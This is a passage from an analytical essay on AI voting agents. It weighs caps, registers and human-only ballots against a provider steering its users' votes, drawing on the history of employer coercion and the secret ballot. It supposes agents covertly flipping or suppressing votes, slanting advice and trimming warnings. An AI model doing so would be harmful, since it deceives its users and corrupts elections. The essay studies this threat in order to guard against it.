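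The method would work less well for catching a provider that steers votes. It requires each person's record over several votes, which a secret ballot hides. Even with full records, if a provider flipped 3% of votes, the other 97% would still be cast as its users wanted, so the method would still group users by their politics rather than by their provider. A regulator would instead have to treat everyone whose agent one company can steer as a single bloc, whether or not the company has ever steered them.

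### Why separate providers may still vote alike

Agents from competing companies may also favor the same positions. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, some operators adapt another company's model, and a developer can train a new model on an older one's answers. A bias in the shared text or the original model can therefore reappear in several products, although later training may weaken it.

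In both the Japanese and the Dutch tests of voting advice, models from competing companies favoured the same few parties. Common ancestry among the models could explain this, but neither study traced the result to it, and the Japanese Communist Party's open website may explain much of the Japanese result.

Correlation matters because the main attraction of having many providers is that their leans might cancel out. Suppose 20 providers of equal size each have a lean with standard deviation σ, and any two leans have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their average is

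σ × √((1 + 19ρ)/20)

If the leans are independent, this is 0.22σ, and most of the bias disappears. If ρ is 0.5, it is 0.72σ, which is not much better than having a single provider. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a regulator would need to estimate the real value before relying on competition. If the models share a parent, a developer that deliberately altered it to steer users' agents might also reach the users of companies that had no part in the plan.

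### Capping each provider's votes

Lawmakers or a DAO could forbid any one provider's agents from casting more than, say, 5% of the votes. They would have to specify whether that means 5% of all votes or 5% of the votes that agents cast, which is a stricter cap. The table reworks the example for both caps.

| Case | Votes handled | Votes changed, at 3% | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, votes flipped | 1,200,000 | 36,000 | 0.72 points |
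| No cap, votes suppressed | 1,200,000 | 36,000 | 0.36 points |
| Cap of 5% of all votes | 500,000 | 15,000 | 0.30 points |
| Cap of 5% of agents' votes | 150,000 | 4,500 | 0.09 points |
| Stricter cap, but eight providers use one steered model | 1,200,000 | 36,000 | 0.72 points |

Under the stricter cap, a provider would have to flip 24% of its users' votes to move the margin by the same 0.72 points. Some of those users would surely notice, and an audit could detect a shift of that size far more easily than one of 3%. A cap also makes conspiracy harder. Fábrega and colleagues show that a briber must corrupt more voters as power becomes more dispersed. Similarly, a steerer who needed eight independent companies would have to trust many more people to keep quiet.

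As the last row of the table shows, eight companies could evade the cap by each staying under 5% while renting the same model, so the cap has to apply to developers and common owners as well as brands. That leads to disputes over which models count as the same, since there is no obvious point at which a retrained model stops being a copy of the original.

Some DAOs might prefer to discount large holdings instead of capping them. Under quadratic voting, a holder of *n* tokens gets √n votes, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes in one account but 1,000 votes if split evenly over 100 accounts. A provider wouldn't need to split the tokens itself, because its users already have separate accounts. Quadratic voting may also make bribery cheaper, according to *DAO Decentralization*.

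The stricter cap requires at least 20 providers, and if only four exist, most people who want an agent can't have one. A blind voter might find that the only provider whose agent works well with a screen reader is full. Places would probably go to whoever signed up first, and if early users differ politically from late ones, the cap itself would bias the result.

### Existing caps on proxies and helpers

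Election law already limits how many voters one person may act for. In the United Kingdom, the Elections Act 2022 lets someone serve as proxy for at most four voters, no more than two of whom may be domestic voters rather than overseas or service voters.

A 2009 Arkansas law makes it a misdemeanour for anyone but an election official to help more than six voters mark and cast their ballots (*Arkansas United v. Thurston*, Eighth Circuit, 2025). Poll workers must also list the name and address of everyone who helps. According to Courthouse News, the state argues that the limit preserves some privacy for voters who need help and protects them from undue influence, intimidation and fraud.

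Arkansas United, a non-profit organisation that teaches immigrants about voting, sued the night before the 2020 election, arguing that the limit conflicts with a federal rule letting certain voters choose their helper. A district judge blocked the limit in August 2022, but the Eighth Circuit appeals court suspended the order, and the limit applied in that year's general election. In July 2025 the appeals court reversed the decision, holding that only the US Attorney General can enforce the federal rule. It did not decide whether the limit is lawful.

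The challengers told the Supreme Court in their *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026) that private parties had enforced the Voting Rights Act for six decades, and that the Act explicitly guarantees help from someone the voter trusts. The court declined to hear the case in June 2026 (Grajeda, 2026, *US Supreme Court further erodes Voting Rights Act by declining Arkansas case*). The appeals court's ruling now removes an important means of enforcing protections for voters in seven states who have a disability or can't read or write (Wang, 2026, *Supreme Court allows a ruling that ends a tool to protect minority voters*).

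A cap of four or six voters per helper makes sense for relatives and volunteers, who could watch or pressure the people they help, though it also forces an honest interpreter who has reached the cap to turn away the next voter. Lawmakers could not just extend the cap to AI agents. It would amount to a ban if it applied to the company, and applying it to each user's agent would have no effect, because each agent serves one person.

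Arkansas's list of helpers is a more promising model than its limit of six voters per helper. With a register of which provider and model handled each voter's ballot, officials could see how large the blocs were without learning how anyone voted. The register would miss users who hid their agents, and voters might reasonably dislike being on it.

### Limits on delegated weight

Liquid democracy lets members vote directly or pass their votes to someone they trust, who may pass them on again. *Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026) describes an open-source platform of this kind. In its example, Alex delegates to Beth, who delegates to Carlos, so Carlos's vote counts for three. If Beth votes herself, her vote counts for two and Carlos's for one.

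Capping the weight that any delegate collects may not reduce that delegate's power, because weight is a poor measure of power. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi give an example with four voters who hold 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three can outvote the other two voters, so those three have equal power and the fourth has none. A cap of 9 would take three votes from the largest voter without changing anyone's power.

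*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) makes a similar point in its study of LiquidFeedback, the system that Germany's Pirate Party used. In one case it describes, a delegate with four delegations has no more power than a delegate with one, because they can achieve nothing unless they agree. The paper also looks at actual voting histories, because the usual indices of power rest on the same kind of uniformity assumption as coin-tossing.

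Delegation can also spread power, at least where few people vote. Fábrega and colleagues treat a DAO's non-voters as one large bloc, which shrinks as its members delegate their tokens to others. Their entropy measure rises as the largest bloc shrinks. This is reasonable when there are many small delegates, but it can mislead when one provider collects the votes. Suppose half the members are silent, which gives an entropy of 1. If most of them, making up 40% of all members, then delegate to a single provider, the largest bloc shrinks from 50% to 40% and the entropy rises to 1.3. The entropy rises even though the silent bloc cast no votes and the provider now needs only a tenth of the other votes cast to win.

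Macrini rejects any limit on the length of a chain of delegations, because such a limit can silently lose votes when somebody further along the chain changes delegate. Votiverse instead lets members revoke a delegation at any time, always counts a direct vote over a delegated one, and shows members how concentrated power has become when they are about to decide. Macrini leaves open whether such systems drift toward a few super-delegates.

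These protections suit human delegates better than AI agents. A provider's 1.2 million agents would each cast one user's vote, so the platform would show 1.2 million separate delegates unless it also recorded who ran them. The right to override helps only users who suspect a problem. Busy users might well ask the agent to read the warnings for them, which would let the provider shorten or omit the warnings.

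### Portable preference files

A cap would be less of a burden if users could switch providers without starting again. A portable preference file would hold a user's stated views, standing instructions and past votes in a format that any agent could read. Hall's written statement of his views on corporate governance was a simple version. Users could take the file to a rival provider, or give it to two agents and look into the questions on which the agents disagreed.

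A provider can get around this if its own agent writes the file. An agent that summarised a user's worry about electricity bills as a preference for "affordable growth" would pass that slant on to every later agent. Hall found that small changes of wording can alter an agent's votes, so the user ought to read the file and preferably keep their original words in it. Agreement between two agents also proves little if they share a parent model.

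Switching takes effort, and people who delegate their votes to save time are unlikely to spend it comparing providers. The file is more valuable for disabled users, because it could also record the settings that make an agent usable. But it would be a detailed, easily copied account of someone's politics, so an employer or a hacker might want it too.

### Reserving binding votes for people

The simplest limit is to let agents advise and draft but require a person to make every binding choice. Because the user sees the ballot before it counts, the provider can change a vote only by changing the user's mind. This rule also stops agents from casting votes based on what they infer their users want, and it partly addresses Schneier and Sanders's worry about citizens losing the habit of political argument.

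The drawback is that a busy person can take part in only so many decisions. The frequent ballots with hundreds of items that Schneier and Sanders imagine would become unworkable, or only people with time to spare would vote in them. A strict rule could also shut out voters who cannot mark a ballot without software. It would have to distinguish between software that records a choice and software that makes one, though the same program may do both.

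Polling stations can enforce such a rule fairly well, but online a user can give an agent their password, and a compulsory "confirm" button may only teach people to press it without reading.

A provider's advice can steer a vote even when a person casts it. The formula covers this case if it is multiplied by *c*, the fraction of steered users who follow the advice. If half do, the provider in the example election moves the margin by 0.36 points instead of 0.72, and it can get back to 0.72 by slanting its advice to twice as many people. In obscure contests, where voters have little other information, *c* may be close to 1.

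According to Pew, roughly 3% of American adults asked chatbots for help choosing a candidate. If they also made up 3% of voters, and one company advised all of them and switched one in ten of their votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.6 points.

A human-only rule therefore reduces a provider's power but doesn't eliminate it. For public elections, which are infrequent and hard to undo, that reduction seems worth the inconvenience, provided disabled voters can still use software to record their own choices. The rule is much harder to justify for a DAO that votes every week on small grants, because many members would probably not vote at all if their agents couldn't vote for them. A cap on bloc size that counts related models together would do more good in that case.

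## How employers and landlords controlled open ballots

Where ballots were open, employers and landlords controlled blocs of other people's votes. To do this, they needed voters who depended on them for work, housing or credit. They also had to find out how each person voted, threaten to take the job or home away, and carry out the threat often enough for people to believe it. If any of these conditions was missing, they could lose control of the bloc, because a threat means little to someone who can easily find other work or whose vote nobody can see.

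### Dependence

*Mind How You Vote, Boys* (Cohn-Postar, 2020), a history that draws heavily on disputes over seats in Congress, dates the worst of the practice in the United States to the years between the financial panic of 1873 and the presidential election of 1896. Even in fairly prosperous years, 15–20% of wage workers could expect three or four months without work, often in winter. In 1872 Congress set federal elections for early November, so workers voted just as losing a job became most dangerous.

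A company that also owned its workers' homes had more power over their votes. In 1878 most of the Kennedy family worked at the Manchaug Mill in Massachusetts and lived in a tenement that the mill owned. Terrence Kennedy, a retired veteran who didn't work at the mill, tried to organise a speech for Benjamin Butler, who was running for governor on a pro-labour platform. The company served the family with notices of dismissal and eviction before the election, but let them stay long enough to vote. Cohn-Postar explains that the company cared less about the family's votes than about making an example of them. The notices intimidated neighbours, who came to Kennedy at night to say that they wanted to vote their consciences, but that winter was near and they had families.

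Democratic landowners and bankers in the American South had a hold over Black sharecroppers similar to the one landlords in Chile had over their tenants. Merchants in Mississippi threatened to stop hiring the cart drivers who delivered goods in Natchez if they voted Republican.

### Seeing the ballot

Before 1888 most Americans voted with ballots that the parties printed and handed out near the polls. Anyone could watch a voter carry one to the ballot box. At New Almaden, a California mercury mine with its own company town, voters in 1886 picked up their ballots at the company store, and the two parties' ballots were noticeably different shades. The election inspector held up each ballot and read out the voter's name, while the mine's cashier stood by with a book listing every registered voter in the mine. Workers widely believed that a bad mark in the book meant dismissal.

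Small State Big History, a Rhode Island history website, reprints an account of similar methods in the state. In Hope Village, the Republican ballot had a distinctive colour, and employees of the Hope Manufacturing Company watched the ballot box all day. In Providence in 1876, the timekeeper of the Corliss Steam Engine Company stood at the polls and made a note as each of its workers voted.

Some workers in Woonsocket got round this by accepting their employer's ballot, then swapping it for one hidden in a pocket. Once the employers realised, a machine shop supervisor made his men walk to the box with their ballots held at head height. The account comes from a Democratic campaign book of 1880, whose compilers had good reason to pick the worst stories about Republican employers. But the details are specific, and records from California and Germany also describe watchers with lists of names.

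### Threats

Some employers openly told workers that their jobs depended on their votes. In Portland, Maine, in 1880, the overseer of a city road crew followed his men to the polls shouting, "Mind how you vote, boys; vote for your bread and butter." Other employers only implied the threat. At a San Francisco shipyard in 1886, a foreman walked a congressional candidate, Charles Felton, around the floor and told the men that electing him would mean work for some of them. One labourer later testified that the men understood they would lose their jobs if they voted for anyone else. The superintendent denied any intimidation but agreed that the foreman had probably said something of the kind.

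Vague warnings are hard to judge because they may also be honest forecasts. In 1876 two granite companies in Westerly, Rhode Island, circulated a handbill telling their workers that a Democratic victory would badly hurt business. An employer is entitled to believe that, but the forecast becomes a threat when the same employer chooses whom to lay off and knows how each worker voted. Norman Kelley, who owned a quarry on an island in Lake Erie, made the threat explicit in 1884. He said he would discharge half of his seventy employees if the Democrats won, and would naturally keep those who had voted for "our interest and their own".

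Cohn-Postar separates intimidation, which threatens to take away something the voter already has, from bribery, which offers something new. Some employers did both. In 1874 the federal navy yards at Charlestown, Massachusetts, and Portsmouth, Virginia, roughly doubled their workforces in the week or two before the election. Foremen watched the new men vote, and payday came a few days later. The House of Representatives' Committee on Elections called this bribery, but a labourer who had already earned those wages could reasonably have taken it as a threat to withhold them.

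Employers sometimes controlled votes to help their business rather than out of party loyalty. James Hickey, an unemployed miner, wrote to Congress that the Erie Company was Democratic in strongly Democratic districts, Republican in strongly Republican ones, and both in doubtful ones. That is only one man's account, but it fits Cohn-Postar's view that many employers wanted contracts, tariffs and friendly officials. An AI provider that steered votes to protect its own business would be acting much the same way.

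### German workers and the men who kept lists

From 1871, German men aged 25 and over could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament. *Electoral Intimidation by Employers* (Mares, 2015) describes how companies formed their workers into columns and marched them to the polls. Supervisors made sure each man went in with the ballot his employer wanted. Near the polling place, the employer's representatives recorded how every employee voted on a *Gegenliste*, or counter-list. The employer then used the list to decide whom to punish, with dismissal as the harshest punishment.

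The lists were possible even though German law promised a secret vote. The ballots and urns were so badly designed that party representatives could still see how people voted, as Mares explains in *The Adoption of Electoral Reforms* (2015). Economic dependence made this flaw much worse, because workers who couldn't find another job had to take threats of dismissal seriously.

Charnysh's *Degrees of Freedom* gives two examples from voters' petitions to the Reichstag. In Bochum in 1878, foremen from a smelter herded workers to the polling station, gave them Liberal ballots just before they went in, and threatened to dismiss anyone who voted differently. In Wanzleben in 1907, an estate inspector and the owner of a sugar factory took Social Democratic ballots and leaflets from workers' houses, left Liberal ballots instead, and marched the workers to vote. Germany had tightened ballot secrecy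 in 1903, so it may have seemed safer to take away the workers' Social Democratic ballots beforehand than to rely on watching them vote.

Petitioners challenged a fifth of all Reichstag seats and accused private employers or landlords in a fifth of those disputes, or about 4% of all seats. They accused state officials in 57% of disputes. The gap may partly reflect what the Reichstag was willing to punish. Deputies often dismissed complaints about employers, arguing that a worker had freely accepted the job and could leave it, even though the threat of dismissal worked because workers needed their jobs.

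### The closed precincts of Huerfano County

In *Neelley v. Farr* (1916), the Colorado Supreme Court had to decide whether a fenced and guarded coal camp could also be a public voting precinct. The case arose from an election in Huerfano County, where the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company and the Victor Fuel Company owned most of the mines.

Union miners went on strike in September 1913, and there was serious violence until federal troops restored order the following May. The strike was the only issue in the November 1914 election. The Republicans sided against the strikers and ran Jeff Farr, who had been sheriff for years, for another term. The Democrats ran E. L. Neelley.

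That July the county commissioners, all Republicans, had redrawn the precincts so that each of seven coal camps had its own. Apart from a few ranches in one precinct, the companies owned or controlled all the land and buildings, and every resident worked for the companies or their allies. The polling places were on company premises, and all the election judges and clerks were company employees except one, a saloon keeper who was Farr's partner. The law entitled the Democrats to their own judges, but these had to be camp residents, and those who testified described themselves as "Jeff Farr" or "Carlson-Farr" Democrats.

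Visitors needed a pass. Guards told a man delivering furniture to get his from Farr, and showed him a list of people to keep out, including Neelley and the Democratic chairman. Republican candidates came and went freely. E. Weitzell, a manager at Colorado Fuel and Iron, testified that he tried to keep out anyone hostile to the company's interests. On election day Neelley, acting as a poll watcher, needed an escort of soldiers to reach one polling place.

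The Democrats did get permission for one meeting, in a public school at the Oakview camp. The speaker, Joseph Patterson, saw the mine superintendent stop men on their way to the school and talk to them. The men turned back, and Patterson gave up. Robert Young, a candidate for county commissioner, had once worked in the mines and knew a superintendent. He got into some of the camps, but the superintendent rebuked him when his companion handed out campaign cards.

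Many voters in the camps couldn't read English. Election judges illegally marked some of their ballots for them. Company employees also handed out a card printed with a large R. A voter slid it down the ballot until the R lined up with the one in "Republican", then made a cross at the top. The company had already made the choice by handing out the card, so nobody needed to see the finished ballot. The court called the result "plainly a dictated coal company vote".

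The totals in the judgment show how much the camps mattered:

| | Farr | Neelley | Farr's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven closed precincts | 677 | 46 | 94% |
| Rest of the county | 1,876 | 2,178 | 46% |
| Whole county | 2,553 | 2,224 | 53% |

Neelley would have had to disqualify 330 of Farr's votes to win by striking out illegal votes one at a time. The court found specific acts of fraud in every closed precinct, but witnesses could not identify enough tainted votes to change the result, so the court had to decide whether to throw out all the votes from those precincts.

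The court adopted the reasoning of an earlier Arkansas case. A court can count illegal votes and subtract them, but it can't count the votes that fear has changed, because frightened people tend to keep quiet. If courts cancelled only the votes they could count, they would encourage intimidation. So when intimidation is widespread enough to make the result uncertain, the court must throw out the whole poll.

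This rule also cancels honest votes. The court answered that objection with reasoning from its earlier decision in *Vigil v. Garcia* that if somebody has to lose a vote, it should be the residents of the precinct where the fraud took place, rather than people elsewhere whose honest votes the fraud would outweigh.

Farr's lawyers defended the closed camps as an "industrial necessity". The Colorado Supreme Court replied that the companies had given up the right to treat their camps as private when they let them become precincts. Without the seven precincts, Neelley led by 302 votes, and the court ordered Farr to leave office immediately. The same ruling gave three other county offices to the challengers. The court issued it on 21 June 1916, more than nineteen months after the election.

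### A controlled bloc or a like-minded one

Chief Justice Gabbert dissented. Many people in the camps had replaced strikers, who had threatened and assaulted them for it. These replacement workers believed that Republican officials would protect them. "Entertaining these beliefs, for whom would they vote?" he asked. He denied that anyone had kept the Democrats from campaigning. He found evidence of only one voter using the R card, and thought that some workers would have come forward if the companies had coerced them.

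Justice White, who agreed with the majority, read the same record differently. He said some voters had testified that they voted Republican because they expected to lose their jobs otherwise, but he didn't think the case depended on their testimony. In his view, an employer that shut one party out of a precinct made a free election there impossible, whatever its reasons and whether or not it had threatened anyone.

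The disagreement can't be settled from the vote totals. Farr won 46% in the rest of the county, but those voters included strikers and their supporters, so that figure is a poor guide to how the camps would have voted freely. Given the results in the other precincts, Farr needed 513 of the camps' 723 votes, or 71%, to win. If Gabbert was right about the workers' fears, Farr could plausibly have won that share without the companies' help. The court may therefore have removed the man a fair election would have chosen, but it could fairly answer that the companies had made it impossible to find out.

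The majority and White both looked mainly at the conditions in which people voted: who could enter the precincts, who ran the polls, who kept the voter lists and whether voters could hear from the other side. Outsiders can check these conditions without knowing why anyone voted as they did. A town may vote 94% for one candidate simply because its residents agree, but then it has no need for guards to keep the other candidate out.

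Congress had usually applied a stricter test. In 1875 George McCrary, a congressman from Iowa, published a treatise that defined intimidation as a display of force that ought to have frightened "men of ordinary firmness". Cohn-Postar points out that this let politicians decide how brave a worker should have been. The House committee used this standard in the case of the Portland road crew, whose ballots had helped Thomas Reed win his seat by 123 votes. It found that threats to the men's jobs were hardly "such an overthrow of men's wills" as the law could notice, in effect treating their votes as freely given. Reed kept the seat and later became Speaker of the House.

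This is hard to reconcile with the evidence. One bricklayer on the crew whispered to poll workers that he would have voted differently if he could, and a foreman stood about five feet from the ballot box. The Colorado judges would probably have given these facts more weight, though the road workers' polling place, unlike the coal camps, was open to both parties.

Congress could also use a broader rule than McCrary's test, dating from 1917. According to *Cannon's Precedents, Volume 6*, which collects past rulings of the U.S. House of Representatives, official returns could be invalidated "only in event of fraud", if the election board lacked authority, or if irregularities made the result uncertain. The last ground resembles Colorado's and would seem to leave room for rejecting a poll without proof about each voter.

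Employers' power over voters was later disputed in Hawaii, then a US territory. In 1934 Samuel King beat Lincoln McCandless by 1,857 votes to become its delegate in Congress, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 2*. McCandless alleged that sugar companies had coerced enough plantation workers to decide the result. The companies had the means to do so. *Report of Elwyn J. Eagen on the Hawaiian Islands* describes an industry that controlled where its employees lived and which doctors they saw. Congress refused to unseat King. It could do so without finding that the workers had voted freely, because McCandless had to prove that the companies controlled their votes. The committee that reviewed the challenge reported in May 1936, when most of King's two-year term was over.

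When a result is very close, a challenger may need to challenge only a few votes rather than a whole bloc. In 2010 a recount in a Democratic primary for the Missouri House gave John Rizzo 664 votes and Will Royster 663. Royster alleged, among other things, that people had improperly instructed voters who didn't speak English at two polling places, according to the Missouri Courts. Striking two of Rizzo's votes would have put Royster ahead, so there was much less reason to reject every vote from those places. Rizzo kept the nomination.

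Another remedy is to hold the election again. North Carolina ordered a new election after an operative working for a Republican candidate ran an illegal absentee-ballot scheme there in 2018, as Cohn-Postar describes in The Conversation. A new election gives honest voters another chance, whereas annulment drops their votes. But a rerun would have done little good in Huerfano County unless somebody had first opened the camps.

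Courts would face the same problem of proof if thousands of people using one company's voting agent all voted alike, because the users might share the same politics. Colorado's questions would still be useful, because a provider that decides what its agents read can shut out one side as effectively as a guard at a gate. But the remedy would be much harder to apply. The coal companies' votes were all in seven precincts, whereas a provider's users would be spread across many. Annulling whole precincts would mostly cancel other people's votes, and a secret ballot would make it impossible to pick out the votes the agents had cast.

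### What the records leave out

Most American evidence of this kind comes from losing candidates who were trying to win the seat. They hired lawyers, chose their own witnesses and had no reason to look for workers who had willingly voted as their boss wanted. The other side could also call witnesses, which makes the testimony more reliable than newspaper stories, but politicians judged it. In North Carolina in 1898, a store owner told a Black wagon driver named West Ray that he would get no more deliveries if he voted Republican, then offered him three dollars, and finally had a group of white men push him away from the polls. The evidence of intimidation in that district was strong, including a lynching the night before the election. Yet the Republican-controlled House seated the Republican challenger by only 129 votes to 127.

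Complaints are also a poor measure of how common coercion was. The official digest of contested congressional elections for 1865–71 mentions economic intimidation four times, and the one for 1876–80 contains dozens of examples. Cohn-Postar reasonably connects the increase with the depression that began in 1873, though political attention had also changed. Democrats had begun to publicise the coercion of white factory workers in the North, partly to distract from their party's violence against Black voters in the South. Employers had been threatening Black workers since the 1860s, but this had caused far less alarm.

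German petitions have somewhat different weaknesses. Any eligible voter could file one within ten days of the election, and the state paid the costs, so the evidence depends less on defeated candidates. The Reichstag received 73 petitions in 1890, whereas an American congressional election in the late nineteenth century produced about 13 on average. But Charnysh notes that people had little reason to protest when the winner was far ahead. An employer who controlled a district completely might therefore draw fewer complaints than one who controlled it only partly. Mares's detailed analysis of employers' methods covers 15% of the contested elections, so it is a better guide to how the methods worked than to how often they succeeded.

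Some coercion never reached the records. About a dozen workers told California's Democratic committee that foremen at the Mare Island Navy Yard had made them hold up their ballots in an 1882 election. None of the yard's 650 men would testify in public, because they expected to lose their jobs, and the committee dropped the case. In 1885, after a Democrat became president, the new Secretary of the Navy ordered the yard to discharge the foremen involved.

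## What the secret ballot stopped, and why it would not stop a provider

Foremen such as those at Mare Island needed to know how their men had voted, and the secret ballot prevents them from finding out. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, define it by two requirements that the political scientist Stein Rokkan set out in 1961. Voters must be able to hide their votes from people who might punish them, and they must be unable to prove to anyone how they voted, even if they want to.

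The first requirement depends on the second, which is less obvious. If a worker can prove how he voted, his employer can demand the proof and treat a refusal as a confession. The worker can also sell his vote. For this reason, secrecy is compulsory in modern elections, as Buchstein (2010) stresses in *Public Voting and Political Modernization*. Officials have to impose it even on voters who would happily do without it.

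### The parts of the reform

Countries adopted the secret ballot in stages. It required written votes, ballots that all looked alike and a private place to mark them, and many countries had one of these for decades before they had the others.

Until 1872 a British voter announced his choice aloud, often in front of the town hall, and a clerk wrote it down beside his name, occupation and address. The Ballot Act, which became law on 18 July that year according to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*, replaced this with paper ballots. But voters who couldn't read still told the clerk their choice, often within earshot of party agents, and a court hearing an election dispute could trace a ballot to the person who cast it.

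Paper ballots do little for secrecy if the parties print them, as the coloured ballots of Rhode Island and California showed. The Australian colony of Victoria solved this in 1856 with an official ballot that listed every candidate and looked the same for every voter. Massachusetts copied the "Australian ballot" in 1888, and other American states followed. Other countries let the parties go on printing ballots but had voters put them in uniform envelopes.

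Germany had paper ballots from 1871, but the official in charge of the polling station put each one in the urn and had plenty of chances to work out how the person had voted. A 1903 law added standard envelopes and a better booth, and standard urns followed only in 1913. Sweden didn't print official ballots until 1970, and its voters can still pick up a party's ballot in full view of others, so Teorell and colleagues conclude that Sweden still fails Rokkan's second requirement. Nobody suspects Swedish parties of exploiting this on any scale, and imperfect secrecy can work well where few people have a reason to spy on voters.

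### Why Chilean landlords sold votes cheaply

Chile ended open voting in 1925 but kept party-printed ballots until 1958, so a voter who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. On the big estates, many permanent workers, called *inquilinos*, had no chance to ask. They lived on the landlord's property, often under arrangements passed from parent to child. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) describes landlords who taught *inquilinos* to sign their names, because only literate people could register, and then went with them to the polls. The practice was so well known that people disputing an election cited a result the landowner disliked as evidence of fraud.

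An *inquilino* was poor, but he was better off than the migrant labourers he would join if the landlord evicted him. Baland and Robinson trace this advantage to the difficulty of supervising farm work. A landlord who can't watch everyone pays his workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they work hard for fear of losing the extra, which economists call a rent. The landlord can use the same fear to demand their votes.

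A later paper, Baland and Robinson's *The Political Value of Land* (2011), reduces the condition for control to one line:

R ≥ p + v

Here R is the worker's rent, p is what a party would pay for his vote if he were independent, and v is how much he values voting for the party he prefers. Suppose R is 30 pesos, p is 10 and v is 15. If he left the estate, he would gain 25 and lose 30, so he stays and votes as he is told.

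The same figures explain why parties went to landlords for votes. Imagine that the left offers 10 pesos for a vote and the right wants to outbid it. A left-wing smallholder would want 25 from the right: 10 to match the offer and 15 for voting against his own side. The landlord will sell a left-wing worker's vote for 10, since he doesn't share the worker's politics and already pays the rent to get the harvest in. (The payment need not be cash. It could be a seat in Congress or a favourable policy.)

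A secret ballot leaves the worker's rent, R, unchanged but makes it harder for the landlord to learn how the worker voted. If the landlord detects a disobedient vote with probability q, a worker who votes freely gains v and risks an expected loss of qR. With a rent of 30 and a free vote worth 15, the threat fails once the chance of detection falls below one half. This simple extension of Baland and Robinson's model suggests why even imperfect secrecy can let many people vote freely.

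### What happened after 1958

On 31 May 1958 Chile adopted a single official ballot listing every party. Baland and Robinson compared parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, leaving out those whose census and electoral boundaries they could not match. They split the sample at the median ratio of *inquilinos* to registered voters and looked at the average vote for right-wing parties, which big landowners traditionally supported.

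| Municipalities | Right's share, 1957 | Right's share, 1965 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer *inquilinos* | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 points |
| More *inquilinos* | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 points |
| Gap | 17.0 points | 2.9 points | −14.1 points |

In the province of Colchagua, a stronghold of the landowners, the right fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

Baland and Robinson kept these figures when they revised the paper and added the elections of 1949 and 1953. They found that *inquilinos* had raised the right's share by about as much in those years as in 1957, so the gap wasn't already closing before the reform. The published article, *Land and Power* (2008), repeats the conclusion that the difference between the two kinds of municipality completely disappeared.

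The 14.1 points are probably an upper estimate of secrecy's effect. The right was losing support across Chile, mostly to the Christian Democrats, and it lost half its vote even where *inquilinos* were few. If it had lost the same proportion everywhere, its share would have fallen by about 25 points in municipalities with many *inquilinos*, leaving only five or six points for secrecy to explain. In Baland and Robinson's main statistical model, which compares each municipality with itself over time, *inquilinos* no longer made any difference to the right's vote by 1965. A simple line through that year's results still slopes upward, but only about a quarter as steeply as in 1957.

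Land prices provide separate evidence, and they could react much faster than voters. If an estate came with votes, a buyer would have paid extra for them, and that premium should have vanished with the 1958 reform. Baland and Robinson collected 1,117 farm advertisements from the newspaper *El Mercurio* between August 1956 and December 1960. After the reform, the average real price of a hectare fell by 36%, and it fell most in provinces with many *inquilinos*. Baland and Robinson estimate that control of votes had made up about a quarter of the value of land.

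These were asking prices, not sale prices, and landowners may have been cutting them because they feared that a left-wing government would seize their estates. Baland and Robinson answer that a conservative won the presidency in 1958 and that share prices stopped falling for a while. That is reasonable, although shareholders had less to fear from land reform than landowners did. As a rough check, they also estimated what the votes on a large estate would have sold for at the prices parties paid in Chilean cities around 1915. The votes came to between 4% and 13% of the estate's value counting only the *inquilinos*, and between 7% and 26% counting their wives as well. A quarter is therefore possible but on the high side.

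### What replaced coercion

After Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, the price of a bribe fell by half, according to Teorell and colleagues' account of Kam's *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections* (2016), which covers more than 500 elections. A candidate will pay less for a promise he can't check. The price dropped below a day's wages, so a bribe no longer made up for the pay many voters lost by going to vote.

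After the secret ballot was introduced, candidates spent more of their money on food, drink and payments to supporters for turning up. A buyer can't see how someone votes in a booth, but he can still check whether they turned out or stayed at home. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) notes that politicians in New York turned to buying turnout after the state adopted the secret ballot, and that party workers may pay an opponent's likely supporters not to vote.

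American politicians found other methods. *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes* (Kuo and Teorell, 2017) covers 465 disputed elections to the House of Representatives. As states adopted the Australian ballot, accusations of bribery and intimidation declined, but accusations of stuffing ballot boxes and padding the electoral roll with false names increased. The accusations came mostly from losing candidates, who may have alleged whatever they could still hope to prove. The shift still makes sense, because someone who can no longer control voters has more reason to tamper with the count.

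The reform also shut some people out. After Brazil introduced the Australian ballot in 1955, more votes were blank or invalid, presumably because people who couldn't read couldn't fill it in. With a party-printed ballot, they had only needed to carry it to the box. Software that could read a ballot aloud and record their choice would help such voters a good deal, which is a reason for caution about banning agents from the polling booth.

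Vote buying persists in many countries with a secret ballot. In a 2003 survey in Argentina, where parties still printed the ballots, 37% of voters thought that party workers could find out how someone had voted. Party workers often guess, based on how well they know a neighbourhood. Others check the published total for a polling station. The political scientists Daniel Gingerich and Luis Fernando Medina have modelled this method, and Miguel Rueda, who studied it in Colombia, found more vote buying where polling stations were smaller.

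The reason is statistical. Suppose a broker says he has bought 30 votes at a station with 100 voters. If the other 70 vote as if by tossing coins, the number choosing the broker's candidate has a standard deviation of about four, so a shortfall of 30 would be obvious. At a station with 3,000 voters, the standard deviation is about 27, and the broker could keep the money without buying any votes and probably go unnoticed. Real voters are less random than coins, but officials can still make this check harder by counting ballots from several small stations together.

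Researchers dispute how much of the decline in coercion the secret ballot caused. Aidt and Jensen (2016), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, schooling and the growth of cities were already undermining the trade in votes. Richer voters wanted bigger bribes and, according to Teorell and colleagues, workers who could easily move were harder to threaten, so politicians had less to lose by accepting reform. These trends are a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of a country before and after the reform, but they are a weaker objection to the Chilean study, which compares municipalities over the same years.

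Steering has no such natural check. A provider pays no more to change a rich user's agent than a poor user's, and a user who changes jobs keeps the same agent.

### Control without watching or threatening

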